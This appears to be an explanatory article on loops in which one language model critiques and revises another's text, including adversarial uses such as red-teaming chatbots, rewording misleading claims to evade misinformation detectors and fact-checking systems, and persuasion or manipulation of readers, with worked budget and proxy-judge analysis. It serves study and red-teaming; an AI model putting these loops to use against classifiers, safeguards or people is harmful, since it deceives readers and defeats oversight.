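# Using One Language Model to Critique and Revise Another's Adversarial Text

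## What a critique-and-revise loop is

A critique-and-revise loop produces text with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model writes a text, a model writes a critique of it, and the critique guides the next version, which goes through the same steps. People use these loops for ordinary work such as computer code and customer replies. They also use them for adversarial text, which has to work on a person or system that may resist it, such as a sceptical reader, a spam filter or a chatbot with safety rules.

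Take a clinic that wants residents over forty to come in for a free blood-pressure check. It asks one language model to draft a letter. The draft is correct and dull: it opens with two paragraphs on heart disease, uses the word "hypertension" without explaining it, and leaves the date and place to the very end. A second model reads the draft and lists these faults, adding that the letter never mentions how long the check takes. The first model then gets its draft back together with the list and writes a new letter, with the date and place at the top and a line about the check taking ten minutes. (The clinic had better supply the ten minutes. A model with a gap to fill may make the number up.)

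The first model is the writer and the second is the critic. A judge, which may be a third model, a simple program or the clinic's manager, decides whether the new letter is good enough. The target is whoever or whatever the text should affect, in this case the residents. One pass of criticism and revision is a round, and the loop runs until the judge accepts the letter or the budget runs out. The obvious alternative is single-model prompting, in which the clinic asks one model for the letter, once or several times, without a critic.

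A judge returns a verdict, such as 6 out of 10 or "the second letter is better", while a critic returns reasons and proposed changes. The two roles are easy to confuse, especially as one model often does both jobs. A critique such as "move the date to the top" gives the writer something specific to change, which a score alone does not.

### What makes a text adversarial

A text is adversarial when its author shapes it to overcome the target's resistance, whether that is a reader's settled opinion, a classifier's decision rule or an AI system's safeguards. The clinic's letter is not adversarial in this sense. The word describes how the text relates to its target, not whether its author is moral. In red-teaming, people attack a system with its owner's consent to find and repair weaknesses, and the text they use may be identical to an unauthorized attacker's.

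Persuasion has the same ambiguity. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines it as an intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. A loop can be used for either of the two kinds the paper distinguishes: rational persuasion, which argues openly, and manipulation, which covertly exploits the other party's reasoning, for example through deception.

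The target may be a person. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that writes replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine and tests them on simulated supporters of those claims. The target may also be a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as spam and not spam. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which models reword a misleading claim to evade a detector without changing its meaning. Or the target may be another AI system, whose developers want to know whether some input can get it to do what they trained it not to do. These categories can overlap. Wei and colleagues also cover fact-checking systems that run on language models, which are classifiers with all the weaknesses of an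 AI system.

For anyone building a loop, these targets differ most in how easily one can tell whether the text worked. If the target is a classifier, the experimenter can feed it thousands of texts, compare its labels with the correct ones, and calculate an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the text achieved its stated goal. Somebody must also check that the original meaning survived, because a rewriter can always get past a spam filter by writing something that is not spam.

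An AI system's reply is as visible as a classifier's label, but someone has to decide whether the reply is acceptable. A person's beliefs show only in what the person says or later does. Someone who has read the first version of a letter can't read the second without being influenced by the first, and a new reader may react quite differently. Recruiting readers also costs money, and testing manipulative text on them may be unethical, which Dementaviciute and colleagues give as one reason for automated methods. A loop aimed at a classifier can therefore use the real target as its judge in every round, while a loop aimed at people usually has to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the desired result.

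### Where the method came from

The idea of improving one model by setting another against it is older than chatbots. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two neural networks together. A generator turns random noise into, say, an image of a handwritten digit. A discriminator looks at an image and outputs a single number D, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Both networks train on the same quantity, in which E stands for an average:

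E[log D(real image)] + E[log(1 − D(generated image))]

Training the discriminator raises this quantity, and training the generator lowers it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to a contest between police and counterfeiters. In theory, the contest ends when generated images have exactly the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator can do no better than answer ½ for every image.

People still compare critique-and-revise loops to generative adversarial networks, as Kronfeld and colleagues do with their own loop, but the two work differently. The generator learns only from the discriminator's score, which comes without reasons, and from the direction in which small adjustments would shift that score. Training permanently changes both networks. In a critique-and-revise loop, the feedback is prose, and the models usually stay the same while the text is revised.

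In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model wrote questions, a large chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. No model acted as a critic. With no special training, the first model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies, which comes to more than 18,000 failures. When the researchers trained that model on the classifier's score, the rate at one setting rose above 40%, but the questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the same word. Perez and colleagues also warned that classifiers of harmful text flag some harmless replies and miss some real failures.

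A critic that gave its feedback in words appeared later that year, used for defence. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts designed to draw harmful answers. They had it criticise its own answer against a written principle, picked at random from sixteen, and then rewrite the answer. They did this four times for each of some 180,000 prompts and used the revisions to train a less harmful model. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, though on inspection the first revision made most of the improvement.

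A year after Perez and colleagues, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned critique and revision into a general recipe that needs no training. One model, M, is both writer and critic, with different instructions for each job:

- first draft: y₀ = M(x)
- feedback: fₜ = M(x, yₜ)
- next draft: yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Here x is the task, yₜ is the draft after t rounds, and fₜ is the criticism of that draft. The model rereads the whole history each round to avoid repeating mistakes. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the feedback indicates that nothing more needs fixing. Madaan and colleagues asked for feedback that was "actionable" (it proposes a change) and "specific" (it points to the phrase at fault). Across seven tasks, the revised outputs beat the same model's one-step outputs by about 20 percentage points on average. Revision brought almost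 no improvement in mathematics because the model seldom noticed its own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) separated the roles that *Self-Refine* had merged. An "Actor" (the writer) attempts the task, an "Evaluator" (the judge) scores the attempt, and a "Self-Reflection" model (the critic) turns the score into a note on what went wrong. The note goes into a memory that the Actor reads before trying again. The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. This design was arguably more important for adversarial uses than *Self-Refine*'s, because a classifier also returns little more than pass or fail, and *Reflexion* showed how to turn such a limited result into usable advice.

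By 2026 these pieces had become standard. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses Reflexion as a ready-made design in one of its household agents. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the number of papers on feedback in words at several hundred, up from a handful in early 2020. Many of the critics they describe also read the results of software tests or web searches, argue with other models, or store lessons for later tasks. Developers also use written criticism to train models, as Bai and colleagues did.

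Critique-and-revise loops have also come to use more models. In Kronfeld and colleagues' system, 18 models, each imitating a real pro-Russian account on the social network X, score every reply and list its good and bad points. Another model summarizes the comments, and yet another uses the summary to rewrite the instructions for the model that writes the replies.

### What "persuasive" means, and three ways to measure it

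Persuasiveness is how far a text moves its readers towards a view or an action. For the clinic, the most direct measure would be the number of residents who turn up, but most studies use a measure that is easier to collect.

The closest substitute is a change in belief. Researchers ask readers how strongly they agree with a claim before and after they read the text, ideally with a control group that reads something else. The method is slow and depends on readers reporting their beliefs accurately, but it does test whether those beliefs change.

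A cheaper method is to show people two texts and ask which is more convincing, as Kronfeld and colleagues did with a handful of politics students. But in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of human raters agreed on the more persuasive of two arguments only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A text may also seem convincing without being a good argument. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) collected 9,702 such choices on political debates between people and models. The nine model set-ups took the top places in the ranking based on these choices, but dropped substantially when formal rules of argument decided who had won.

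A message can seem convincing without changing anyone's mind, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude movement as separate outcomes. A 2007 meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, gives some support for trusting perceptions. Across 40 cases, it found a correlation of .41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. But suppose some residents rate every letter highly and attend regardless of which letter they get, while their neighbours do neither. Ratings and attendance will then correlate, but the correlation won't help anyone choose between letter A and letter B.

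The cheapest way to judge a text is to ask a model. It can rate the text from 0 to 100, pick the better of two, or play a reader and report whether it has changed its mind. Loops use such ratings because they need a verdict in every round. How well the ratings substitute for human responses depends on which response they are meant to predict. The model judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the human majority on 72% of pairs. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) set a harder test, in which eight models judged whether replies on a Reddit forum had changed the original poster's opinion. Posters on the forum publicly mark the replies that do. The models' agreement with the posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies used different material, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the suspicion that models are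 better at guessing which text people will call persuasive than whether it will change a mind. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found a result somewhere between these two. A model scored how far people's stated positions shifted during a conversation, and its scores correlated modestly with the people's own reports.

Automated methods do not agree much with each other either. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published methods on the same fifteen models. The rankings from the eight reliable methods had an average correlation of 0.25, which fell to about zero for the five most advanced models. This is partly because some models refuse manipulative tasks, so a low score can reflect unwillingness rather than inability. The choice of simulated reader also affects results. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an ordinary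 language model playing the reader was too easily persuaded by a deliberately naive persuader, while a simulator with an explicit model of the reader's beliefs was not.

### What researchers disagree about

Every round costs money that could instead pay for more drafts, so the loop should be compared with best-of-N, which draws N independent texts from one model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. A fair comparison gives each method the same number of model calls, tokens (the word fragments that models process) or attempts on the target. Early work already gave reason to doubt the value of the critique, because Bai and colleagues found that leaving it out and asking only for a revision made no noticeable difference for their larger models.

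Even if criticism helps, it is unclear whether it has to come from a different model. The clinic used two models, but *Self-Refine* used one and still gained. The argument for a second model is that a writer that misses a fault while drafting may well miss it again while reviewing. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when critic and writer share blind spots, so a second model with the same blind spots would not help much.

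A loop that raises a judge's score by ten points may make the text much more persuasive to readers or have no effect on them. Even without a loop, the evidence on persuasion by models is mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing model-written and human-written messages and found an average difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, with large variation between studies.

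It is unclear who benefits from the loop. Kronfeld and colleagues say their system would work as well for harmful messages as for replies to them. They think the added danger lies mostly in convenience, because running the loop is easier than testing on a live audience, and they have withheld their refined prompts for that reason. A red team gets the same convenience, but it also has permission to attack the real system, and the system's owner can fix the flaws it finds.

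## How a loop with several models is built

Critique-and-revise loops differ a good deal in size, but the same few steps describe nearly all of them. Let x be the text (in the *Self-Refine* formulas above, x was the task) and let t count the rounds, so that x₀ is the first draft:

- try the text: sₜ = J(xₜ)
- criticise it: cₜ = C(xₜ, sₜ)
- rewrite it: xₜ₊₁ = W(xₜ, cₜ)
- stop, or start again with xₜ₊₁

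J is the judge, or the target itself when its response is visible, and s is the result J returns, which can be a score, a label, or a yes or no. C is the critic, c is its criticism, and W is the writer.

In this arrangement the writer has no direct contact with the target, so all its information about why the last version failed comes from c. If the critic attributes the failure to the tone of the clinic's letter when the actual problem is a missing address, the writer will revise the tone.

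The loop also needs a rule for which version to return, because the newest may not be the best. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) had seven openly available models translate sentences from the British and German parliaments, then revise each translation once after a critic had reviewed it. Average quality on an automatic scale out of 100 fell from 83.5 to 82.1, and the stronger translators often spoiled translations that had been fine. A simple safeguard is to keep the best version so far. In *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), a new version replaces the current best only if the judge prefers it, and the criticism is saved either way. Under this rule, the text can still get worse, but only in ways the judge misses.

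### A score, or a criticism in words

The reason to add a critic, rather than send the writer only the judge's score (such as "6 out of 10, try again"), is that a score carries very little information. Lee and colleagues point out that a preference between two versions conveys at most one bit and doesn't explain why one version was better. They compare the difference to finding the bottom of a valley with or without knowing which way the ground slopes. In one of their tests, a model wrote code that draws a unicorn, and the feedback included advice such as "make sure the legs are connected to the body". They argue mathematically that, under idealised assumptions, the number of steps needed does not grow with the complexity of the problem when feedback gives a direction, but grows exponentially when it gives only scores. They offer this as motivation and do not claim that it holds for real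 text.

Some experiments support this. *GEPA* (2025), a method that improves a model's instructions by having a model reflect in words on what went wrong, beat a standard way of training on scores by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Lee and colleagues' method beat the same training method on all four tasks where they compared the two. Neither result isolates the effect of words, because the training method changes the model itself while the other two change only its instructions. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) makes the same argument about information, and warns that training against a score improves results at first but eventually over-optimizes for the score. Most builders use both kinds of feedback, choosing which version to keep by its score and using the words to guide the next one.

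In *EvoIdeator* (2026), where the texts are research proposals, each written criticism identifies the passage at fault, the problem with it, and the smallest edit that would fix it. More detail than that may make revisions worse. Liu and colleagues presented the same criticisms in a short and a long form, keeping the score, the main issue and the recommendation unchanged. The short form led to better revisions in all 42 combinations of translator and language pair, averaging 83.3 against 80.7. They suggest that extra detail may lead the writer to try to change too many things, or that short criticism may look more like the instructions that models learn from in training, but they did not test either explanation.

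An older experiment had the same problem. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue for an answer to a question about a story, and used critics to strengthen the arguments. When a critic listed five points, the debaters acted on all of them and exceeded the word limit. The team settled on critiques of two points and at most 150 words.

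In the translation study, even the short criticisms left quality about where it began. Asking for a second version with no criticism raised it by 0.4 points, though on a smaller sample. These results cast some doubt on the value of criticism, but they may not carry over to persuasive writing, because a dull letter has much more to fix than a well-translated sentence.

Good criticism does not guarantee a good revision either. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, replaced the critic with a program that could not be wrong. The tasks had checkable requirements, such as an exact number of words or certain words in certain places, and after each version the program listed every requirement still unmet. Each model could revise up to eight times. Average success across three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for the weakest of 19 models to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with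 Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. General ability does not explain all of the gap. Starting from identical drafts, the small model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three models of roughly its size. A builder therefore has to choose a writer that acts well on criticism, as well as a critic that gives good criticism. The best models of 2026 have nearly solved this problem for faults that a program can count, but faults such as a condescending tone in a letter are harder to count.

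### One critic, several, or an imagined reader

A single critic model takes little compute, but it misses some faults every time. Using several critics catches more, but the loop then needs a step that turns their comments into advice the writer model can follow.

When a loop produces several criticisms, it can pass on one of them or merge them. Khan and colleagues had a critic write several criticisms of the same argument, had another model rate how useful each one was, and showed the writer only the highest-rated one. Kronfeld and colleagues instead use a mediator that condenses the comments of all their simulated readers into five good points and five bad ones. Choosing one criticism gives the writer coherent advice but may discard the only comment that points out a particular error, such as a wrong address. Merging keeps more of the comments but may tell the writer both to shorten the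 letter and to explain more in it. In *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026), the writer can refuse a suggestion, in which case a model with no part in the dispute decides.

As with a second model, extra critics help only if they find different problems, and Tayal and colleagues warn that passing every comment to every model gets expensive. Builders can give each critic a different task, such as checking clarity or accuracy, or give the critics different information. In the debate experiment, the critic had access to the story, so it could spot missing evidence. Another model picked the most useful criticism without access to the story, which the judge whom the debaters had to convince also lacked.

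A critic can also play the part of the reader. An ordinary critic compares the clinic's letter with its general idea of a good letter. A model playing a 58-year-old bus driver who avoids doctors might instead object that the clinic is open only during his shifts, a problem an editor would probably miss. The model can play this reader in every round. But its objections are invented, and real bus drivers may not share them. The risk grows if the same simulated reader also serves as judge, because the writer can then raise its score by satisfying an imaginary person.

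### Rewriting the text or the instructions

In the basic loop, the writer gets its old letter back and changes it. The alternative is to change the instructions and have the writer start afresh. If pₜ stands for the instructions in round t, the loop becomes:

- write: xₜ = W(pₜ)
- revise the instructions: pₜ₊₁ = C(pₜ, xₜ, sₜ)

*GEPA* does this for general tasks, and Kronfeld and colleagues do it for replies to propaganda. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) does it for reworded claims that test fact-checking systems.

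Improved instructions can be reused. A clinic writing to forty neighbourhoods can use them for every letter, though a clinic with only one letter to send may as well revise the letter itself. Revising the instructions also helps when the task is to reword an existing text, because each version starts from the original, whereas small errors can accumulate when a writer revises its own revisions. However, starting afresh can lose a good sentence that nobody had complained about, and changing the instructions has less predictable effects than changing a paragraph.

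### How much to remember

The formulas so far give the writer only the latest version and the latest criticism. It may therefore cut a paragraph in round two because the letter is too long, then restore it in round four because the letter explains too little. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues give the writer every past criticism along with the best version. They report that their method works much better over long runs than TextGrad, an earlier method that uses only the latest version.

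Memory has drawbacks too. The writer has to process more text in every round, and Tayal and colleagues warn that a bad lesson, once stored, keeps causing mistakes. Old drafts may also keep a model stuck. Jiang and colleagues found that in 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, the model at some point submitted an exact copy of one of its earlier drafts. They then took runs stuck in this way and deleted everything except the current draft and the list of faults. Compared with keeping the full history, this made the next draft new 42 percentage points more often for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points more often for GLM-4 9B, another small model, but final success rose by only 11 and 5 points. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made it harder for the model to produce a new draft.

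Forgetting changes what a model does next but doesn't much improve its final result, at least for small models on this kind of task. Many builders compromise. Kronfeld and colleagues have a model summarise each simulated reader's history every five rounds, and Zhou and colleagues keep a list of rejected suggestions so that the same argument doesn't start again. In Bethany and colleagues' loop, a version given the full history did somewhat better than one given only the last attempt.

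### When to stop

A threshold suits a judge that answers yes or no, because the verdict can't improve after a yes. The threshold is more arbitrary when the judge gives marks out of ten. If the clinic requires a 9, the loop may never end, and if it accepts a 7, the loop may end too soon because the judge marked a mediocre letter generously.

A fixed number of rounds makes the cost predictable, but wastes money on letters that were finished in round one. Most loops therefore set a maximum and also stop early if progress stalls. Lee and colleagues stop after a set number of rounds, or earlier if several in a row bring no improvement. Kronfeld and colleagues stop after 25 rounds, or after eight without progress. How long to wait depends on the task. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, several models were still getting better at hitting an exact length near the eighth revision, while most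 of the gains on placing required words came early. An exact repeat of an old draft is a bad sign. Among runs still unfinished after four revisions, the odds of later success were about 95% lower for runs that had only repeated old drafts than for runs that had never repeated one, after adjusting for how far each run still had to go. This is a correlation, but a builder can still use repetition as a stopping rule.

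A model can also decide when to stop revising. In one test setting of *RefineBench* (2025), the model gets no feedback and has to judge for itself whether to continue. *CoRefine* (2026) bases the decision on signals of the model's confidence and needs 1.4 to 4.8 rounds on average, while the voting method in the same comparison always uses its whole budget.

A loop can fail without anyone noticing. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Reflexion on mathematics problems with a very small model that judged its own answers. The model marked every answer correct, so it never retried. The method still did well for the compute it used, because it amounted to one ordinary attempt. Anyone who looked only at the results might have credited reflection. A builder should at least record how many rounds each run took.

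### Keeping a revision honest

A loop selects for whatever raises the judge's score, and there are usually ways to raise it that nobody wanted. Builders therefore add checks that a version must pass before its score counts. If each check k gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the rule is a product:

K(x) = k₁(x) × k₂(x) × … × kₙ(x)

Jiang and colleagues define success as a product that becomes zero if any requirement fails, so a model has to meet every requirement in the same draft. Without that condition, a writer could meet the length limit in round two by deleting the address, then put the address back in round three and break the limit again.

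The usual checks concern meaning, fluency and length. A program can count words or look for a date using very little compute, and it gives the same answer every time. Khan and colleagues used a simple text match to verify that quotations came from the story. Meaning is harder to check. Bethany and colleagues combine automatic measures of similarity with one model that checks whether the central claim is still there and another that checks fluency. They set the thresholds using judgements from three people, who agreed perfectly about fluency but only moderately well about sameness of meaning, with a score of 0.61 where 1 is perfect. Each revision should be compared with the original, because if it only has to resemble the previous version, small changes can add up to a large one.

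Without such checks, a text may drift from its task. Khan and colleagues saw debaters who were defending the wrong answer concede to their opponents after receiving criticisms that no defender of that answer could meet. The team reduced the problem by repeating the assigned answer alongside the criticism and allowing the debater to ignore points that would hurt its case. They also discarded revised arguments that referred to the criticism, which the judge was not meant to know about.

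Bloat is more common. Adding a sentence is an easy way to answer a complaint, and language-model judges tend to prefer longer arguments. Khan and colleagues therefore generated extra arguments and discarded those outside a set range of lengths. Bethany and colleagues checked meaning and fluency but not length, and their successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals.

Revision can also remove too much, because a critic told to challenge a text will find things to cut. When Zhou and colleagues applied their reviewers to a task that required complete coverage, the documents shrank by 17% on average and lost necessary content. The obvious remedy is a list of items that must stay, if someone can write it in advance.

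When a version fails a check, the builder can discard it or send it back for revision. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the second approach in *Communication is All You Need* to generate persuasive dialogues. A monitoring model checks whether each new line breaks off, repeats an earlier line or leaves the topic, and returns faulty lines with a diagnosis to the model that wrote them. This saves lines that need only a small repair, but each return requires another model call.

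### The letter again, and what 19 calls can buy

Suppose the clinic builds a loop using Khan and colleagues' pattern. In each round, a critic writes four separate criticisms, another model picks the most useful one, and the writer revises the letter to address it. The clinic runs three rounds. Its manager scores the letters out of ten, so scoring needs no model calls, and a small program rejects any letter that lacks the date, the address or the phone number. The scores in this example are invented.

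| Stage | What happens | Manager's score | Model calls so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Two paragraphs on heart disease, date and place at the end | 4 | 1 |
| Round 1 | Chosen criticism: the date and place come too late. The writer moves them to the top. | 6 | 7 |
| Round 2 | Chosen criticism: the part on heart disease is too long. The writer cuts it, and the phone number goes with it. | none (rejected by the program) | 13 |
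| Round 3 | Starting again from the round 1 letter. Chosen criticism: it doesn't mention how long the check takes. The writer adds the ten minutes that the clinic has supplied. | 7 | 19 |

Each round takes four criticisms, one choice and one revision, which is six calls. The first draft and three rounds together take 1 + 3 × 6 = 19 calls.

The letter's rise from 4 to 7 doesn't show that criticism helped, because the loop used 19 calls and the first draft used only one. The same 19 calls could produce nine independent drafts and have a model score each one once, with one call left over. If first drafts vary widely, with some deserving a 3 and others an 8, the best of the nine could easily match or beat the loop's letter without any criticism. Mirzaei makes the same point about *Self-Refine*, where three rounds of criticism and revision take seven calls, so the fair comparison is with seven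 independent attempts.

A matched budget means an equal number of calls, tokens or attempts on the target, and the choice of unit can greatly change how many drafts the loop should be compared with. If a letter is 200 tokens long, a criticism 60, and a choice or a score one, then the clinic's loop writes four letters, twelve criticisms and three choices, or 1,523 tokens in all, leaving aside the instructions included in every call. That is enough for seven scored drafts, compared with nine when counting calls. But a model must also read the whole letter to write each criticism. Counting the tokens read as well as those written, the loop uses 6,023, enough for fifteen scored drafts. If the limit is how many letters the manager will read, the right comparison is with three drafts, because the manager read only three of the loop's letters.

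The number of calls also depends on who judges the letters. If a model, rather than the manager, had scored those three, the loop would have used 22 calls, enough for eleven drafts.

Researchers do in fact count differently. Mirzaei counts the tokens that a method writes, including criticisms that never reach the final answer, and compares each method with repeated sampling at that method's own measured cost. He also recalculated part of the comparison with reading included. A method that drew eight solutions and then asked the model to pick the best read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each one it wrote, against 0.22 to 0.37 for sampling with a simple vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) converts everything into computation. If a model has P adjustable numbers (its parameters), then one call costs approximately

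2 × P × (tokens read + tokens written)

and the total is the sum over all calls, including those to a separate scoring model if there is one. This has the advantage of charging more for a large critic than for a small one, which a count of calls does not.

In attacks on a real system, the number of attempts on the target often matters most, because the system's owner may limit attempts or charge for them. A loop can then use a lot of criticism between attempts and still count as efficient. The same holds for text meant for people, since each attempt needs a new reader.

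Even with equal compute, comparing a loop with independent drafts can be unfair if the method for choosing among the drafts is poor. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) compares a correction loop with best-of-three sampling on turning questions into database queries. The sampling method kept the first query that returned anything. With the older model GPT-4o, it scored 0.467, below the 0.527 of a single attempt, while the loop scored 0.542. Sampling also used a more random setting than the single attempt, so the weak selection rule may not explain the whole loss. A better rule would have had to check whether the queries were right, which is most of what the correction loop does.

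## Three explanations of why revised text scores higher

The score of the clinic's letter rose from 4 to 7 in three rounds, which has three possible explanations. The information explanation is that the criticism contained something the writer could use. The selection explanation is that the clinic simply kept the best of the writer's tries. The judge-pleasing explanation is that the letter moved closer to the judge's taste without getting any better at bringing residents in.

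### Information: criticism tells the writer what to change

It is easier to tell that a speech is dull than to write one that isn't. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this to the amount of searching involved. A writer has to find a good text among a vast number of possible ones, while an evaluator has only one text to assess. The gap should be wider in creative work, because the text also has to differ from what already exists.

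The critic can add information even when it is the same model as the writer and has no extra facts. A language model writes from beginning to end, so it settles the opening before the rest exists. The critic reads the finished letter, where it is obvious that the date comes last.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that some false claims take as much expertise to catch as the right answer takes to produce. For example, a critic has to know the correct threshold for high blood pressure to notice that a letter gives the wrong one. Tayal and colleagues add that when an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own feedback can't supply what is missing. The information explanation is therefore most convincing when the critic has something the writer did not, such as a reference book, a test result or a fresh view.

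A fresh view can help a lot because the critic doesn't know what the writer was told. Suppose the clinic's instructions to the writer include its address on Mill Road. The writer may then produce "come to the clinic on Saturday", which makes sense to anyone who has read the instructions. A critic that gets only the letter, like the residents, will find no address in it.

A critic that plays a sceptical reader, like the imagined bus driver, can also raise objections before real readers do. If it objects, "I feel fine, so why would I go?", the writer can add that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. A writer who produced a new draft without seeing the objection would answer it only by chance.

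Finally, naming a fault narrows the search. Suppose a letter involves five choices with four options each, and only one of the 1,024 combinations is right. If the clinic learns only whether the whole letter is right, it may need all 1,024 tries. If the critic names the first wrong choice each time, 16 tries are always enough. If the critic also gives the right option, six are enough, and if it supplies the whole correct letter, two are. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) work out the general pattern in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. With L steps and S options for each, the difficulty grows as S^L when the feedback is only a right-or-wrong verdict on the whole answer, as S × L when it identifies the first mistake, and as L when it also corrects that mistake. The difficulty stays constant when the feedback gives the full answer.

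The guarantees require that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback is unbiased, meaning roughly that it is correct on average. A critic that is consistently wrong about what residents want is biased, and its advice could be worse than none. Real letters also have many good versions rather than one.

Lee and colleagues also calculate how slowly best-of-N improves without directional feedback. In their idealised model, a text varies along d independent dimensions and the drafts fall evenly around the ideal. The average shortfall of the best draft then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−2/d). Halving it takes 32 times as many drafts when d is 10, and about 1,000 times as many when d is 20. This probably underestimates best-of-N, because language models do not spread their drafts evenly over all possible letters, and most of their drafts are already near a reasonable one.

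### Selection: more tries, with the best one kept

Suppose the critic answers every draft with irrelevant text, such as a recipe. The writer still produces a new letter in every round, and some score higher than others by chance. If the clinic always keeps the highest-scoring letter so far, the score of the kept letter never falls. Anyone who charted that score would see steady improvement and might well credit the critic.

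The size of this effect depends on how much the drafts' scores vary, which the standard deviation measures. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected score of the best draft depends only on the number of drafts, the average score and the standard deviation. The figures below come from a table published by the University of Washington.

| Independent drafts | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average draft |
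|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 1.49 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 2.07 |

Going from one draft to four adds 1.03 standard deviations, but the next twelve drafts add only 0.74. Still, a loop that uses as much compute as 16 drafts has to gain more than 1.77 standard deviations over a single draft to beat picking the best of the 16.

The clinic's loop used as many calls as writing nine drafts and scoring them with a model would. We assume for now that this model gives the same scores as the manager. If first drafts average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the best of nine has an expected score of 7.0, as good as the loop's letter. If the standard deviation is 1, the expected score is only 5.5, and the loop has clearly done better.

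The same reasoning applies to a target that gives a yes or no, such as a spam filter. If each independent draft has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of four passes is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With sixteen drafts it is 97%. A writer that fails four times out of five and never improves can therefore reach an attack success rate of 97% within sixteen attempts. Stopping at the first success is also a form of selection, even if the loop has no rule for keeping the best version.

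If selection alone explained the higher scores, a loop should do worse than best-of-N, because successive revisions resemble one another and leave less to choose from. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the best of four is only 0.73 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.03 for independent drafts. The loop also uses additional compute to generate the critiques.

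Selection can't return a letter that the writer would never have written. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that best-of-N only picks among the model's own outputs, so its chance of finding a rare one depends on how rare it is and how many drafts it draws. If the writer mentions the length of the check in one draft out of a thousand, sixteen drafts will almost certainly miss it, while a critic can ask for it in the first round. Selection also helps little when the writer produces nearly the same letter every time, because a gain of 1.77 standard deviations is small when the standard deviation is tiny.

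### Judge-pleasing: the score rises more than the persuasiveness

Both explanations so far take the judge's score at face value. But the score is a proxy, and it is the score that decides which letter survives. To see what this does to a gain, let P be the judge's score and G the real persuasiveness, each measured in standard deviations from the average draft. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

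G = ρ × P + a remainder unrelated to P

Now take the draft with the highest P out of sixteen. Its P is 1.77 on average. Its remainder is zero on average, because the choice depended only on P and the remainder has nothing to do with P. With a correlation of 0.3, the expected gain in real persuasiveness is therefore

0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves this for any number of drafts. Intuitively, a letter can reach the top of the ranking by being persuasive or through any other quality that raises the judge's score. At a correlation of 0.3, persuasiveness accounts for 9% of the variation in scores (0.3²), so the winner's high score comes mostly from other qualities. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) expresses the same relation as a noise-to-signal ratio, √(1/ρ² − 1), which is about 3.2 here.

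Suppose the average letter brings in 10% of residents, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between letters. A perfect judge choosing from sixteen drafts would pick one that brings in 11.8%. The judge with a correlation of 0.3 would pick one that brings in 10.5%, but would rate it as highly as the perfect judge rated its own pick.

A poor judge needs many more drafts to match a good one. A perfect judge gains 1.03 standard deviations by choosing from four drafts. To gain as much, a judge with a correlation of 0.3 needs a draft that it scores 3.43 standard deviations above average, which takes about 2,000 drafts. Reddy M and Karmakar also give a simpler formula, N^(1/ρ²), but warn that it overstates the penalty at practical budgets. With N = 4 and ρ = 0.3, it gives almost five million drafts.

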